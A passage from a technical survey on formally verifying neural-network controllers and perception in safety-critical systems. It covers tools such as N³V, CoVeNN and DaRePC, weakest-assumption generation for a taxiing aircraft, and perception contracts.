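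These conditions contain squares and products, which verifiers like Marabou do not accept. The team therefore wrote N³V (or NCubeV), which approximates each curve with straight segments, passes the resulting linear problems to an existing verifier, and then checks each suspected violation against the original formula. It can also list every region of inputs in which the network outputs a forbidden action.

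For a cruise-control network with four layers of 64 units, the tool found forbidden actions on about 3% of inputs, some of which led to crashes. The team trained the network further, starting some training runs in those regions. After two rounds, the network was safe except at gaps below 0.08, where a backup braking controller could take over.

A harder test was an airborne collision-avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend. It has eight networks, one for each possible previous piece of advice, and each network has six layers of 45 units. Teuber and colleagues proved two of the networks safe when the intruding aircraft flies level, in about 20 minutes each, and found unsafe regions in the other six. In one case, a pilot who had been told to climb was then told to descend, and the two aircraft came dangerously close six seconds later. The two networks that were proved safe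 for level flight also had counterexamples when the intruder was climbing or descending.

They also trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind. The airship flew 30,000 time steps without crashing, but verification found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the network's input space. The dangerous sequences of gusts were so rare under the random wind used in testing that none had caused a crash.

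Vehicle's main advantage over this approach is that it automates the link between the network check and the safety proof. Teuber and colleagues proved a general theorem on paper that a successful N³V check implies safety, but no program confirms that the formula in KeYmaera X matches the one given to N³V. However, Vehicle can't yet send conditions with squares and products to a solver such as N³V, because those solvers don't support the file format Vehicle needs. Samuel Teuber is an author of both papers.

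### Comparison with whole-loop tools

Reachability tools need no contract, because they analyse the whole loop at once, usually for a bounded time. Teuber and colleagues tried four of them on the larger cruise-control network, covering only 0.009% of the states. Three produced no result, and the fourth, NNV, took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds of driving. N³V took 124 seconds to check the retrained network on all the states, for trips of any length.

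The comparison favours N³V because it started from an invariant that people had already proved. The team therefore also tried to use NNV to show that no trajectory leaves the invariant. Since NNV accepts only straight-edged regions, they had to leave out a strip of states along the invariant's curved boundary. That strip contained the most dangerous states, and with one choice of settings NNV "verified" even the original network, which was known to cause crashes.

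Whole-loop tools do better on easier problems. In an experiment in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Zhou and Tripakis, 2023), NNV took only a few seconds to analyse 50 steps of a loop with a 2,048-unit controller. Such an analysis may be enough for a device that runs briefly and then stops, and it requires no contract.

### Splitting the check of an invariant

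In all the examples so far, people wrote the contract. Zhou and Tripakis compute one automatically, provided that someone supplies a candidate invariant I. To confirm the candidate, they have to show that no single step of the loop leaves I. In symbols, with I′ for the invariant at the next step:

(I ∧ Network ∧ Environment) ⇒ I′.

General-purpose solvers struggle with this formula because the network is so large, and neural-network verifiers struggle because it includes the environment. Zhou and Tripakis introduce an intermediate condition, the bridge, and prove two smaller statements:

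(I ∧ Network) ⇒ Bridge, and (Bridge ∧ Environment) ⇒ I′.

The bridge has to relate the network's outputs to its inputs. Suppose a counter runs through 0, 1, 2, 3 and back to 0, and a network outputs −1 to count up and 1 to reset. A bridge that required only that the output be −1 or 1 would allow the network to count up from 3 to 4. A correct bridge requires the output to be −1 in states 0 to 2 and 1 in state 3.

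The algorithm starts with all of I as one box. A neural-network verifier computes bounds on the network's outputs over the box, and the general-purpose solver Z3 checks whether every resulting next state is in I. If so, the algorithm adds the box and its output bounds to the bridge. If every next state is outside I, the candidate is not an invariant and the algorithm stops. Otherwise, it cuts the box in half along each dimension and repeats the procedure on each piece.

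The test problem involved an object moving through a two-dimensional region. The controllers had two layers, with 32 to 1,024 units in each. When Z3 checked the undivided formula, it took 52 seconds for the smallest controller and 20 minutes for one with 56 units per layer, and it did not produce an answer within an hour for anything larger. The split method produced an answer for controllers of all nine sizes in about three seconds or less. With random noise in the object's movement, the slowest case took just over five seconds.

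Eight of the nine noise-free controllers passed. The method rejected the one with 128 units per layer because the object can leave the rectangle that the researchers had proposed as an invariant. That controller may still be safe, since a different invariant might work.

A bridge is computed from the output bounds of one particular network, so unlike ψ, it may not hold after the network is retrained. Recomputing it takes only a few seconds.

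### Cutting a network by layers

A program can compute numerical contracts between a network's layers, even though the intermediate values have no meaning from which a person could write one. CoVeNN, the tool presented in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025), does this to save memory. Verifiers keep detailed information about every layer in a graphics processor's memory, and large networks use it all up.

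CoVeNN cuts the network into consecutive pieces and applies the simple assume-guarantee rule to them. The guarantee for one piece is a range for each of its outputs, and those ranges are the assumption for the next piece. Data flows only forwards, so the reasoning is not circular.

It is hard to choose ranges that are wide enough to be true but narrow enough to prove the final property. In the paper's worked example, the first piece has two outputs. A quick calculation puts them within ±5 and ±10, which is true but too loose for the proof. Sampling gives ±2 and ±4, which is probably too tight, since samples can miss extreme values. CoVeNN then tries intermediate ranges of ±3 and ±5. The verifier cannot prove these, but its attempt yields valid bounds of ±4 and ±7, which are narrow enough to verify the second piece.

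Duong and colleagues tested CoVeNN on 140 problems from seven image networks, using a graphics processor with 24 GB of memory. Three of the networks were autoencoders, which compress and reconstruct images, and four were ResNet classifiers. The table compares CoVeNN with NeuralSAT alone, which was the better of two existing verifiers. CoVeNN also used NeuralSAT to check the pieces.

| Network | Layers | Units | Solved by NeuralSAT alone (of 20) | Solved by CoVeNN (of 20) |
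|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, base | 20 | 43,000 | 3 | 20 |
| Autoencoder, wide | 20 | 86,000 | 0 | 19 |
| Autoencoder, deep | 28 | 44,000 | 0 | 5 |
| ResNet6 | 20 | 283,000 | 11 | 11 |
| ResNet12 | 38 | 627,000 | 0 | 9 |
| ResNet18 | 56 | 700,000 | 0 | 18 |
| ResNet36 | 110 | 1,032,000 | 0 | 13 |

CoVeNN solved 95 of the 140 problems, and NeuralSAT alone solved 14. Without the step that adjusts the ranges, CoVeNN solved 45. In a separate test on ResNets of increasing depth, the existing verifiers ran out of memory beyond nine residual blocks, the repeated units that make up a ResNet. Cutting the network into pieces made no difference on ResNet6, which fits in memory whole. Separate ranges discard information about how the outputs of a piece vary together, which may be one reason no tool solved 42 of the problems.

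### Limits of controller contracts

CoVeNN's million-unit network is weak evidence that large controllers are within reach, because its problems were easier. Each involved checking whether small changes to one image could alter the network's output too much, whereas a controller contract has to hold for every input the system might encounter. Teuber and colleagues note that verifiers which handle hundreds of thousands of units examine only tiny fractions of the input space. Their own largest network, which they checked over its full input range, had 270 units.

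The number of inputs often matters more than the number of units. Zhou and Tripakis halve a box along each dimension, which gives four pieces with two inputs. This would give 32 pieces with the dosing device's five inputs, and more than a million with 20 inputs.

The inputs must also have a physical meaning, because ψ has to connect the network to equations of motion or chemistry. Positions, speeds and drug levels can appear in such equations but pixels cannot, so perception networks need contracts of a different form. The crosswind proof assumes that the sensor is accurate to within 0.25. If the reading came from a camera and a perception network, that assumption would need a separate justification.

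Finally, someone has to find ψ. The crosswind problem goes back to a program verified in 1990, and the collision-avoidance envelope came from an earlier published proof. For the dosing device, the team restricted when doses could be given so that a simple condition was enough. If ψ is too weak, the proof about the physical system fails, but if it is too strong, a safe network may violate it, for example on a pair of readings that never occurs in operation.

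## Computing the assumption a neural component must meet

In most of the examples above, a person had to find the contract. If everything except the network has a finite-state model, an algorithm can compute the contract instead. It analyses the system without the network and finds the weakest assumption, which forbids only the sequences of network outputs that would lead to a violation.

For a component M₁ and a safety property P, Păsăreanu and colleagues define the weakest assumption A by a condition on every possible partner M₂:

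M₂ satisfies A if and only if M₁ ∥ M₂ satisfies P.

Under any usable contract, a network that satisfies the assumption makes the system safe in the model. The weakest assumption also guarantees the converse, so a network that violates it makes the system unsafe in the model. The hand-written contract for the crosswind car doesn't guarantee the converse, so a network that violates it may still be safe.

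*Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification* (Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer, 2002) introduced the first algorithm and applied it to ordinary software. The group's 2018 proposal for perception networks started from the network and left open how proofs about it relate to the safety of the vehicle. The 2023 version of the algorithm, also for perception networks, instead starts from the vehicle and requires no analysis of the network.

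### The taxiing aircraft

The 2023 example is an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet, a 24-layer network, uses a camera image to estimate the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres, and the heading error, which is its angle to the line in degrees. A controller uses both estimates to steer left, right or straight ahead. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line to remain on the taxiway, and within 35 degrees of the line's direction because it is hard to recover from a larger angle.

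Here M₁ is the controller together with the aircraft, and M₂ is the camera together with the network. To make M₁ finite, the team divided the ranges of position and heading into intervals. In the coarsest version, the aircraft is in the left, centre or right band, with boundaries 2.7 metres on either side of the line, and it points left, ahead or right, with boundaries at about 11.7 degrees. The network therefore has nine possible outputs. In any given state, each steering command has exactly one result. For example, if an aircraft in the centre band is pointing ahead and the controller steers right, the aircraft moves to the right band and points right.

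The team first checked M₁ with perfect perception, using a model checker, which searches every reachable state of a finite model. The checker found no violation, so any danger in the model comes from wrong estimates.

### From the safety property to the assumption

The algorithm represents each component as a graph of states whose arrows carry labels. Two components that share a label must take that step together. In the taxiing system, the labels that M₁ shares with M₂ are the true states of the aircraft, which the camera sees, and the network's estimates. The computation has six steps:

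1. Compose M₁ with an error automaton, which enters an error state as soon as a trace violates P. The estimates can take any value at any time, so this model includes every mistake a network could make.
2. Hide every label outside the chosen alphabet, the set of labels that the assumption may mention. The steering commands, for instance, become silent steps.
3. Propagate errors backwards. If M₁ can get from some state to the error state without any further estimate, that state becomes an error state too.
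4. Determinise the graph. After hiding, one sequence of labels can lead to several states, so the algorithm merges them into one. If any of them is an error state, the merged state is an error state, because the sequence does not guarantee safety.
5. Complete the graph. Wherever a state has no arrow for some label, add one to a new "sink" state that permits everything. M₁ never takes part in these sequences, so the assumption need not restrict them.
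6. Remove the error state and every arrow into it.

The remaining graph is the assumption, and the sequences it contains are the ones that keep M₁ safe.

An example from Giannakopoulou and colleagues shows why the third step is necessary. A component and its environment both write to a shared variable, and the component always takes a lock first. If the environment writes without taking the lock, the component can take it and write at the same time as the environment. Nothing the environment does afterwards can prevent this, so the algorithm moves the error back to the environment's unprotected write. The resulting assumption is that the environment holds the lock whenever it writes.

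For perception, errors also have to propagate back over changes in the aircraft's true state. Otherwise, the assumption could achieve safety by excluding the camera's observation of a dangerous position. The camera observes whatever position the aircraft is in, so the assumption has to rule out the estimate that led there.

If M₁ can't reach the error state after the first step, P holds whatever the network does, so no assumption is needed. If the starting state becomes an error state in the third step, no network can make the system safe, so no assumption is possible and the engineers have to change the controller.

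### A requirement on single images

The weakest assumption concerns whole sequences of outputs, but most test sets contain separate images. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also extract local specifications, which define the estimates the network may output for an image taken in a given true state. For each state in which some estimates lead straight to an error, they list the estimates that do not.

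One local specification applies when the aircraft is between 2.7 and 8 metres to the right of the line and points between 11.66 and 35 degrees to the right. The network must then output one of three combinations:

- centre band, pointing right
- right band, pointing ahead
- right band, pointing right

In the model of the aircraft, continuing straight ahead would take it off the taxiway and steering right would take it past 35 degrees, so only steering left is safe. The controller steers left for exactly these three estimates, so the network may get either the position or the heading wrong by one interval, but not both. An ordinary accuracy test would count two of the three acceptable outputs as errors.

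The coarse model has seven reachable combinations of position and heading. The published error automaton permits three of the nine outputs in each of the two most dangerous combinations and six in each of four others. It permits all nine when the aircraft is in the centre band and pointing ahead, because no single command can break a limit from there.

A network that meets every local specification also satisfies the weakest assumption, but the local specifications can be stricter than that assumption because they don't account for what happened earlier. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest using the local specifications as test criteria and as a more lenient training target. Their industrial partner was already using them to work out requirements for the network. The next section, on perception contracts, covers the separate problem of proving that a network meets them for every possible image.

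### How the computation grows

The team computed assumptions for up to 101 position bands, always with three headings. These assumptions mention only the network's estimates.

| Position bands | States in M₁ | States in the assumption | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 |
| 15 | 2,151 | 43 | 0.14 |
| 51 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 |
| 101 | 92,709 | 301 | 81.5 |

The assumption stays small because it has one state for each combination of position and heading that the aircraft can reach. M₁ grows roughly with the square of the number of bands because it represents true positions together with estimated ones. The computing time grows faster than M₁. Between the last two rows, M₁ becomes about four times as large and the computation takes 28 times as long.

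These figures depend on how many different outputs the controller can distinguish and how detailed the model of the vehicle is. The size of the network does not affect them, which is the method's main advantage. A taxiing aircraft with three headings is a small case, and adding speed or a second vehicle would multiply the states of M₁. Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge that state explosion remains a problem and suggest grouping outputs that the controller treats alike.

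### Monitoring the assumption

An assumption over both true states and estimates is useful for testing, where engineers know the true state. It is harder to check on a moving aircraft, which relies on the network because its true position is unavailable. To allow checks during operation, the team also hides the true states, leaving an assumption about estimates alone. A program can then follow the network's outputs through the graph and stop the system when no arrow matches the next estimate.

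Hiding labels can only make an assumption stricter. If two situations produce the same estimates but only one is safe, a monitor that receives only those estimates has to stop in both. In some systems, no assumption over the smaller alphabet works, and the algorithm returns an empty assumption.

In the TaxiNet model, hiding the true states appears to lose no information, because the starting position is known and each command has a single result, so the sequence of estimates determines where the aircraft is. The seven states of the small assumption match the aircraft's seven reachable combinations of position and heading, and the monitor effectively navigates by dead reckoning. If a real aircraft slipped or turned less sharply than the model predicts, the monitor would track the wrong position and its guarantee would no longer apply. Engineers could give each command several possible results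 in M₁, but determinisation would then forbid more sequences and the monitor would stop the aircraft more often.

To find out how often the monitor would intervene, the team combined it with a table of TaxiNet's error frequencies, measured on 11,108 images. The probabilistic model checker PRISM confirmed that the monitored aircraft never broke either limit. It also computed the probability that the network violates the assumption within a given number of steps. This probability approached 1 for both versions of the network tested as the number of steps grew, but it rose much more slowly for the more accurate version.

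Such a result is hard to avoid if the network has some chance of a dangerous error that does not fade with time. If the chance were 1% at every step, the probability of a violation would be 63% within 100 steps and more than 99% within 500. In this model, the monitor blocks an estimate only when the resulting command would break a limit, so without the monitor the aircraft would almost certainly leave the safe range eventually.

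The monitor therefore keeps the aircraft safe by ending the operation, and long operations will almost always end that way. This may be acceptable on a taxiway, where the aircraft can stop and hand over to a pilot. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so it would need a backup controller that is safe from every state in which the monitor might intervene. The violation curve shows how long a given network can run before a handover becomes likely, which gives developers a reason to improve accuracy even when safety is already guaranteed.

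### Learning an assumption from counterexamples

The algorithm above produces nothing if it runs out of memory, and it always computes the weakest assumption, even when a simpler one would be enough for the particular M₂. *Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification* (Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu, 2003) avoids both problems by building the assumption gradually. It uses L*, Dana Angluin's algorithm for constructing a finite automaton for an unknown set of sequences from the answers to two kinds of query. Here, the unknown set is the weakest assumption, and a model checker answers the queries.

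A membership query tests whether a particular sequence belongs to the set. The model checker runs the sequence on M₁ and returns yes if P still holds. L* records the results in a table with a row for each beginning of a sequence and a column for each ending. If two beginnings have the same results for every ending tried so far, L* treats them as the same state. Once every one-step extension of a state matches an existing state, the table defines a candidate automaton Aᵢ.

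The other kind of query is a conjecture that Aᵢ is correct. The model checker tests it against the two premises of the simple assume-guarantee rule:

- It checks ⟨Aᵢ, M₁, P⟩. If this fails, Aᵢ is too weak, and the counterexample is a sequence that the next candidate must exclude.
- If that check succeeds, it checks ⟨true, M₂, Aᵢ⟩. If this also succeeds, P holds for the whole system and the procedure stops.
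- If M₂ violates Aᵢ, the model checker runs the offending sequence on M₁. If P fails, the system has a real error and the procedure stops. If P holds, Aᵢ is too strict, and the next candidate must include the sequence.

Cobleigh and colleagues illustrate this with a message channel. M₁ accepts a message, sends it to M₂ and waits for an acknowledgement before accepting another. M₂ delivers the message and then acknowledges it. The property requires acceptances and deliveries to alternate, starting with an acceptance. The first candidate assumption has one state and permits sends and acknowledgements in any order. It is too weak, because an early acknowledgement would let M₁ accept a second message before M₂ had delivered the first. The second candidate has two states and forbids an acknowledgement directly after a send. Both premises now hold, so the procedure stops.

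If M₂ could also receive several sends in a row, the second candidate would be too strict. It forbids the sequence send, send, deliver, which is harmless because M₁ never sends twice without an acknowledgement. The procedure would then need two more candidates and would end with the weakest assumption.

The procedure always terminates because each candidate has more states than the one before, and L* makes at most n − 1 wrong conjectures if the weakest assumption has n states. If the computer runs out of memory first, the last candidate may still give engineers a rough idea of what M₁ requires.

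In a test on control software for K9, an experimental NASA Mars rover, the procedure found a real violation with a five-state assumption. Its largest check covered 464 states, compared with 3,630 for the whole system. However, the procedure took 8.6 seconds, compared with 0.5 for checking the whole system at once, because it ran the model checker many times.

A model checker can't test the second premise when M₂ is a camera and a perception network. Cobleigh and colleagues describe a variant that doesn't need M₂ and instead checks whether each candidate assumption differs from the weakest one. That variant could produce a requirement for a network, but it could not stop early on finding that a particular network is safe.

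### Does splitting a system save anything?

The strongest evidence against automated assume-guarantee reasoning comes from *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2008) by Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke, one of whom co-invented the L* method. They compared assume-guarantee reasoning with checking the whole system at once, using two verification tools, FLAVERS and LTSA, and tried every way of dividing each system into two parts. They then added more copies of repeated tasks to see which method could handle larger systems.

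In the few cases where assume-guarantee reasoning could verify a larger system than whole-system checking could, the system was only a few sizes larger. The 2006 version of the study, by Cobleigh and Avrunin with Lori Clarke, concluded that the result "raises doubts" about the usefulness of the approach. The team tried every two-way division, so an unlucky choice of division can't explain the result. Practitioners would usually do worse because they have no quick way to find the best division, and a system with ten modules has 511 possible divisions into two groups.

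*Learning to divide and conquer* (Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, 2008), which Cobleigh also co-wrote, gives a more favourable account of the same experiments. It discusses two of the systems, a model of a self-service petrol station with four properties and a graphical user interface called Chiron with nine. It reports that, for most of these properties, learning performed better than whole-system checking and needed only a one-state assumption.

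The two accounts are compatible, because a method can save memory at a fixed size without avoiding state explosion. If each additional task multiplies the memory required by ten, a method that uses a tenth of the memory can handle only one more task.

The same paper offers a remedy, alphabet refinement. In its example, two clients share a resource that a server grants to one of them at a time. The interface has eight actions, since each client can request, receive, be denied or give back the resource. L* learns an assumption with eight states when it uses all eight actions, but three states are enough when it uses only the four actions for receiving the resource and giving it back.

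Alphabet refinement finds such a subset automatically. It starts with the interface actions that the property mentions. If the proof succeeds, the result is valid, but a reported violation may be a false alarm. For example, if the alphabet omits the action by which the second client returns the resource, a correct run looks as if both clients hold it at once. The procedure therefore rechecks the reported run with all eight actions. If the violation disappears, the procedure adds some of the missing actions and learns the assumption again.

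Păsăreanu and colleagues tested this on properties that had been difficult for the earlier method. The table gives results for the largest version of each system, and also for the next largest version of the last system, a model of flight software from NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers.

| System | Memory with learned assumptions | Memory for the whole system | Time with learned assumptions | Time for the whole system |
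|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol station, 5 customers | 5.3 MB | 6.3 MB | 47 s | 0.8 s |
| Chiron, property 1, 5 display components | 7.8 MB | 13.4 MB | 6.6 s | 1.2 s |
| Chiron, property 2, 5 display components | not finished in 30 minutes | 15.7 MB | not finished in 30 minutes | 1.5 s |
| Rover software, 5 users | 19 MB | 14 MB | 35 s | 28 s |
| Rover software, 6 users | 47 MB | more than 1 GB | 92 s | not finished |

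These results weaken the negative finding but do not overturn it. The last row is a clear success because only the compositional method produced an answer. In the other rows, the memory savings were modest at best, and whole-system checking was faster whenever both methods finished. The comparison also leaves out some of the work of splitting the system. Where they could, the researchers generated every possible order of the modules in advance and chose the one with the smallest interfaces.

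Bobaru, Păsăreanu and Giannakopoulou, in *Automated Assume-Guarantee Reasoning by Abstraction Refinement*, compute the assumption as a simplified version of a component and add detail when the simplification causes a false alarm. Their assumption can be smaller than one from L* because it need not be deterministic. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) gives each component a contract and searches for a separate invariant that proves it. Each invariant only has to hold under its own component's steps, and together the invariants form an invariant of the whole system. The paper reports efficiency gains in two case studies.

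None of these comparisons involves a neural network. A system that includes a perception network can't be checked as a whole, so the computed assumption is useful even if it saves no memory. It turns a limit on the aircraft's position into a requirement on the network's outputs. The negative results apply more directly to M₁. If the conventional part of a vehicle is too large to analyse, dividing it further may not help much.

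A vehicle with several networks raises another difficulty, which Păsăreanu and colleagues leave for future work. If a camera network and a lidar network both inform the controller, the weakest assumption constrains their outputs jointly. To train and test the networks separately, engineers have to divide this assumption into one for each network. There may be many ways to divide it, since a stricter requirement on the camera network can permit a looser one on the lidar network.

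## Contracts for neural perception

The previous section derived what a perception network must output in each true state of a vehicle. Proving that a network does this would require a formula describing every image the camera could take in each state, and nobody can write one. The camera on a car half a metre left of the lane centre records different pixels at noon and at dawn, on wet and dry tarmac, and with or without a lorry ahead.

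Perception contracts avoid the problem by leaving images out of the specification. They treat the camera and the network as one component, h(g(s, e)) in the notation of the first section, which turns a true state s and an environment e into an estimate. A perception contract M maps each true state to a set M(s) of allowed estimates. For an invariant I and a set E of environments, it has to meet two conditions:

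- conformance: for every s in I and every e in E, the estimate h(g(s, e)) is in M(s)
- sufficiency: for every s in I and every estimate ŝ in M(s), the next state f(s, π(ŝ)) is in I

Only conformance involves images, and only sufficiency involves motion. If both hold, a system that starts in I stays there, by the induction in the section on the assume-guarantee rule. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses a slightly more general version, in which the system must satisfy a given safety requirement when M replaces the real perception.

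As with contracts for controllers, the two conditions pull in opposite directions: allowing more estimates makes conformance easier but the safety proof harder.

### From an error bound to an invariant

A one-dimensional example shows how large the sets can be. Let p be a car's distance to the right of the lane centre, in metres. At each step the controller moves the car back by half the estimated distance p̂, and the wind moves it by w, which is at most 0.2 in either direction:

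p′ = p − 0.5p̂ + w.

If the network's error is ε, so that p̂ = p + ε, then p′ = 0.5p − 0.5ε + w. If the car is within 1 metre of the centre and |ε| ≤ δ, then after one step it is at most 0.5 + 0.5δ + 0.2 metres from the centre, which is no more than 1 if δ ≤ 0.6. The contract M(p) = [p − 0.6, p + 0.6] is therefore sufficient for the invariant |p| ≤ 1.

A single error bound is stricter than necessary, because the car can tolerate different errors in different places. Solving |p − 0.5p̂ + w| ≤ 1 for p̂ gives the largest sufficient contract, [2p − 1.6, 2p + 1.6]. At the centre of the lane, the estimate may be wrong by 1.6 metres either way. At the right-hand limit, where p = 1, it may be anything from 0.4 to 3.6, so the network may overstate the distance by 2.6 metres but understate it by only 0.6. The limit on understatement is tighter because an understatement makes the car steer back too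 little.

The choice of invariant also affects how much error is permitted. Control engineers often prove safety by showing that the car never moves further from the centre, that is, |p′| ≤ |p|. Without wind, and with p positive, this permits errors between −p and 3p. At the centre it permits no error, because any error moves the car off the line.

### Building a contract from data

Hsieh and colleagues use data to choose the centre of each set of allowed estimates, and use the safety requirement to choose its size. For their lane-keeping car, they divided positions within 1.2 metres of the lane centre and headings within 15 degrees into 40, 80 or 160 cells. They collected at least 300 simulated images per cell, on three types of road and in two lighting conditions. In each cell, they find the centre of the set by linear regression on the network's outputs, which corrects for any systematic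 bias. An optimiser then finds the estimate closest to that centre that would break the invariant from some state in the cell, and they set the radius just below that distance.

This makes the contract sufficient by construction. The team confirmed its sufficiency by running CBMC, a program-analysis tool, on C code for the controller and the car.

The team measured conformance as the share of test estimates that fell inside the contract. This share exceeded 90% in several of the smallest cells but was low in a band of cells through the middle of the lane. The team's invariant required the tracking error never to grow, which, as in the example above, leaves almost no room for perception errors near the centre. The car is in little danger there, so the failure is due to the invariant rather than the network. Using smaller cells and testing on only one type of road each raised conformance.

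*Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) changed both the invariant and the shape of the sets. The paper measured the tracking error as √(d² + ψ²), where d is the distance from the centre in metres and ψ is the heading error in radians, and allowed it to grow as long as it stayed below 1. Every sampled estimate was acceptable in 22 of 40 regions under the strict invariant and in 30 under the relaxed one.

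Their contracts are decision trees, which a program learns from counterexamples, much as L* learns an assumption. A learner proposes a tree that accepts all the sampled estimates that preserve the invariant. The optimisation solver Gurobi then searches for an estimate that the tree accepts but that would break the invariant. If Gurobi finds one, the learner adds it as a negative example and proposes another tree. The samples came from 24,144 simulated road images and 7,733 simulated images from a farm robot that drives between rows of crops. With the relaxed invariant and the more expressive of two kinds of tree, the program found contracts for all 40 regions of the road problem when the car's speed could vary between 2.5 and 3 metres per second. It also found contracts for all 25 regions of the farm problem.

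One learned contract covers a car that is 0.6 to 1.2 metres left of the centre and pointing slightly back towards it. If the errors in distance and heading add up to less than 0.163, the heading error must be below 0.132. If the sum is larger, it must be below 0.415, and a further inequality links the car's true position and heading to its estimated heading. The contract sets no limit on errors in the opposite direction, which make the car steer harder towards the centre. Astorga and colleagues doubt that a person could have written such a rule.

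On images from 800 further simulated drives, the relaxed contracts correctly accepted or rejected 99.89% of estimates in the regions where all the training estimates had been acceptable, and 88.57% in the other regions. The contracts also reject some incorrect estimates that would do no harm at the time. In one image, the network mistook a three-lane road for a two-lane one. The resulting steering preserved the invariant at low speed but would have broken it at a higher speed, so the contract rejects the estimate at any speed.

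These proofs support no safety conclusion in the regions with unacceptable training estimates, because the contract excludes those estimates and the real network is therefore known to violate it. Gurobi also sometimes returned only false counterexamples, caused by numerical approximation, and the team then accepted the contract as safe while acknowledging that they had not proved it.

### Dividing the states and the environment

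If no contract is both conformant and sufficient, the cause may be a few difficult lighting conditions or starting positions. Li and colleagues' algorithm, DaRePC, searches for these conditions. It starts with all the environments and fits a contract to sampled estimates. It uses regression to find the centre of each set and quantile regression to find a radius that includes a chosen share of the samples. It then computes which states the system could reach under that contract.

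If all reachable states satisfy the requirement, the algorithm stops. If at some time they all violate it, the algorithm reports a counterexample. If only some violate it, the algorithm splits the set of starting states, removes environments in which the estimates were far from the truth, and fits a new contract.

The number of samples comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If p̂ is the share of n samples inside the contract, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true share is at least

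p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

A margin of 1 percentage point with δ = 0.1% requires about 34,500 samples.

The team applied the algorithm to a simulated aircraft and a simulated drone, running the actual perception code in both. The aircraft approaches a runway from 2.3 kilometres away. A neural network finds known points on the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation uses them to estimate the aircraft's position and orientation. The drone flies through a series of gates and locates itself with a particle filter, which tracks many guesses about the drone's position and keeps those that fit the latest image.

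| | Landing aircraft | Racing drone |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 6 | 12 |
| Environment | brightness, angle of the sun | fog, brightness |
| Target conformance | 90% | 70% |
| Samples | 40,000 | at least 5,756 |
| Rounds of refinement | 12 | 23 |
| Conformance on the samples | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Conformance during simulated flights | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Safe flights in the remaining environments | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
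| Unsafe flights in the removed environments | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

The set of remaining environments for the aircraft has an irregular shape that an engineer might not have guessed. At close to normal brightness, some sun angles cause glare that hides the runway points. In dimmer light, the same angles help by lighting the runway. For a second set of starting positions, the algorithm reported a counterexample, and all 30 simulated landings from that set failed.

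In *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) extended the method from staying within limits to converging on the correct approach path. Their contract must ensure that a measure of the aircraft's deviation keeps falling until the aircraft is within 3.6 metres of the path. Not requiring a further decrease inside that distance avoids the difficulty that Hsieh and colleagues had at the lane centre. The algorithm found such contracts, with matching ranges of conditions, for simulated images and for Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports with varying brightness and snow.

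### What a conformance rate supports

The safety theorem requires every estimate to be within the contract, so rates of 92.4% or 98.6% are not enough. The 30 simulated landings produced about 30,000 estimates, of which roughly 410, or about 14 per landing, were outside the contract. Unless those violations were concentrated in a few flights, the theorem did not apply to most of the landings. All 30 landings were still safe, and only one flight left the computed set of reachable states, so the system evidently tolerates some violations. But the evidence for this tolerance comes from the simulations rather than the proof, and 30 successes in 30 attempts are compatible with a true failure rate of almost 10% at the 95% confidence level.

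Hoeffding's inequality also does not strictly justify the sampling bound, because it requires a contract chosen independently of the samples, and DaRePC fits the contract to the same samples that it uses to measure conformance. With 40,000 samples the resulting error is probably small, and conformance was higher in the separate simulated flights. Even a correct bound would hold only for the distribution that produced the samples. The next section covers changed conditions and proofs that allow for a known error rate.

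The definition of conformance treats an estimate as a function of the current state and environment, but the drone's particle filter also uses earlier images. Li and colleagues therefore sampled along the drone's planned path. Their contract describes how the filter behaves on that path, and a drone that reached the same position by a different route might get a different estimate.

The contract is still useful. Astorga and colleagues accept that conformance cannot be proved and recommend extensive testing against the contract instead. Such tests are more informative than tests of whole journeys, because a single bad estimate counts as a failure even if the vehicle completes the journey safely. Engineers need to know the true state to run these tests, so they have to use a simulator or a site with accurate position sensors.

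### Inverse contracts

A vehicle in ordinary operation has only the estimate ŝ, not the true state s, so it cannot look up M(s). An inverse perception contract gives the set of true states that an estimate may have come from. This set, M⁻¹(ŝ), contains every s for which ŝ is in M(s). In the lane example with errors of up to 0.6 metres, an estimate of 0.9 means the car is between 0.3 and 1.5 metres right of the centre. If the invariant holds, the range narrows to between 0.3 and 1 metres.

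Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, trained a small network to produce such sets for a real quadcopter. The quadcopter got its own position from a motion-capture system and used its camera to locate a landing pad. The perception module was a conventional program that recognises a printed marker, and most of its error came from a delay between the camera and the motion-capture system. The network takes the quadcopter's state and the pad's estimated position and returns an ellipsoid that should contain the pad's true position. Training penalises ellipsoids that miss the true position, and it also penalises large ones, because an ellipsoid that filled the room would always contain the pad.

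With 5,000 training samples, the ellipsoid missed the true position in 0.19% of test measurements. The exact sample size is unclear, because the paper describes about 300 measurements per test, and one miss in 300 would be 0.33%. When the researchers increased the camera's delay in four steps without retraining, the miss rate rose to 0.93%, 2.05%, 4.07% and 11.05%.

The quadcopter landed only if the ellipsoid fitted into a box of 10 × 10 × 5 centimetres. Otherwise, it flew closer, to a point on the ellipsoid's surface, and measured again. It landed correctly in all 10 trials, but failed in 9 of 10 when it acted on every estimate regardless of the ellipsoid's size. The ellipsoids helped because the quadcopter could delay landing until it had a better measurement, although the method doesn't guarantee that the next measurement will be better.

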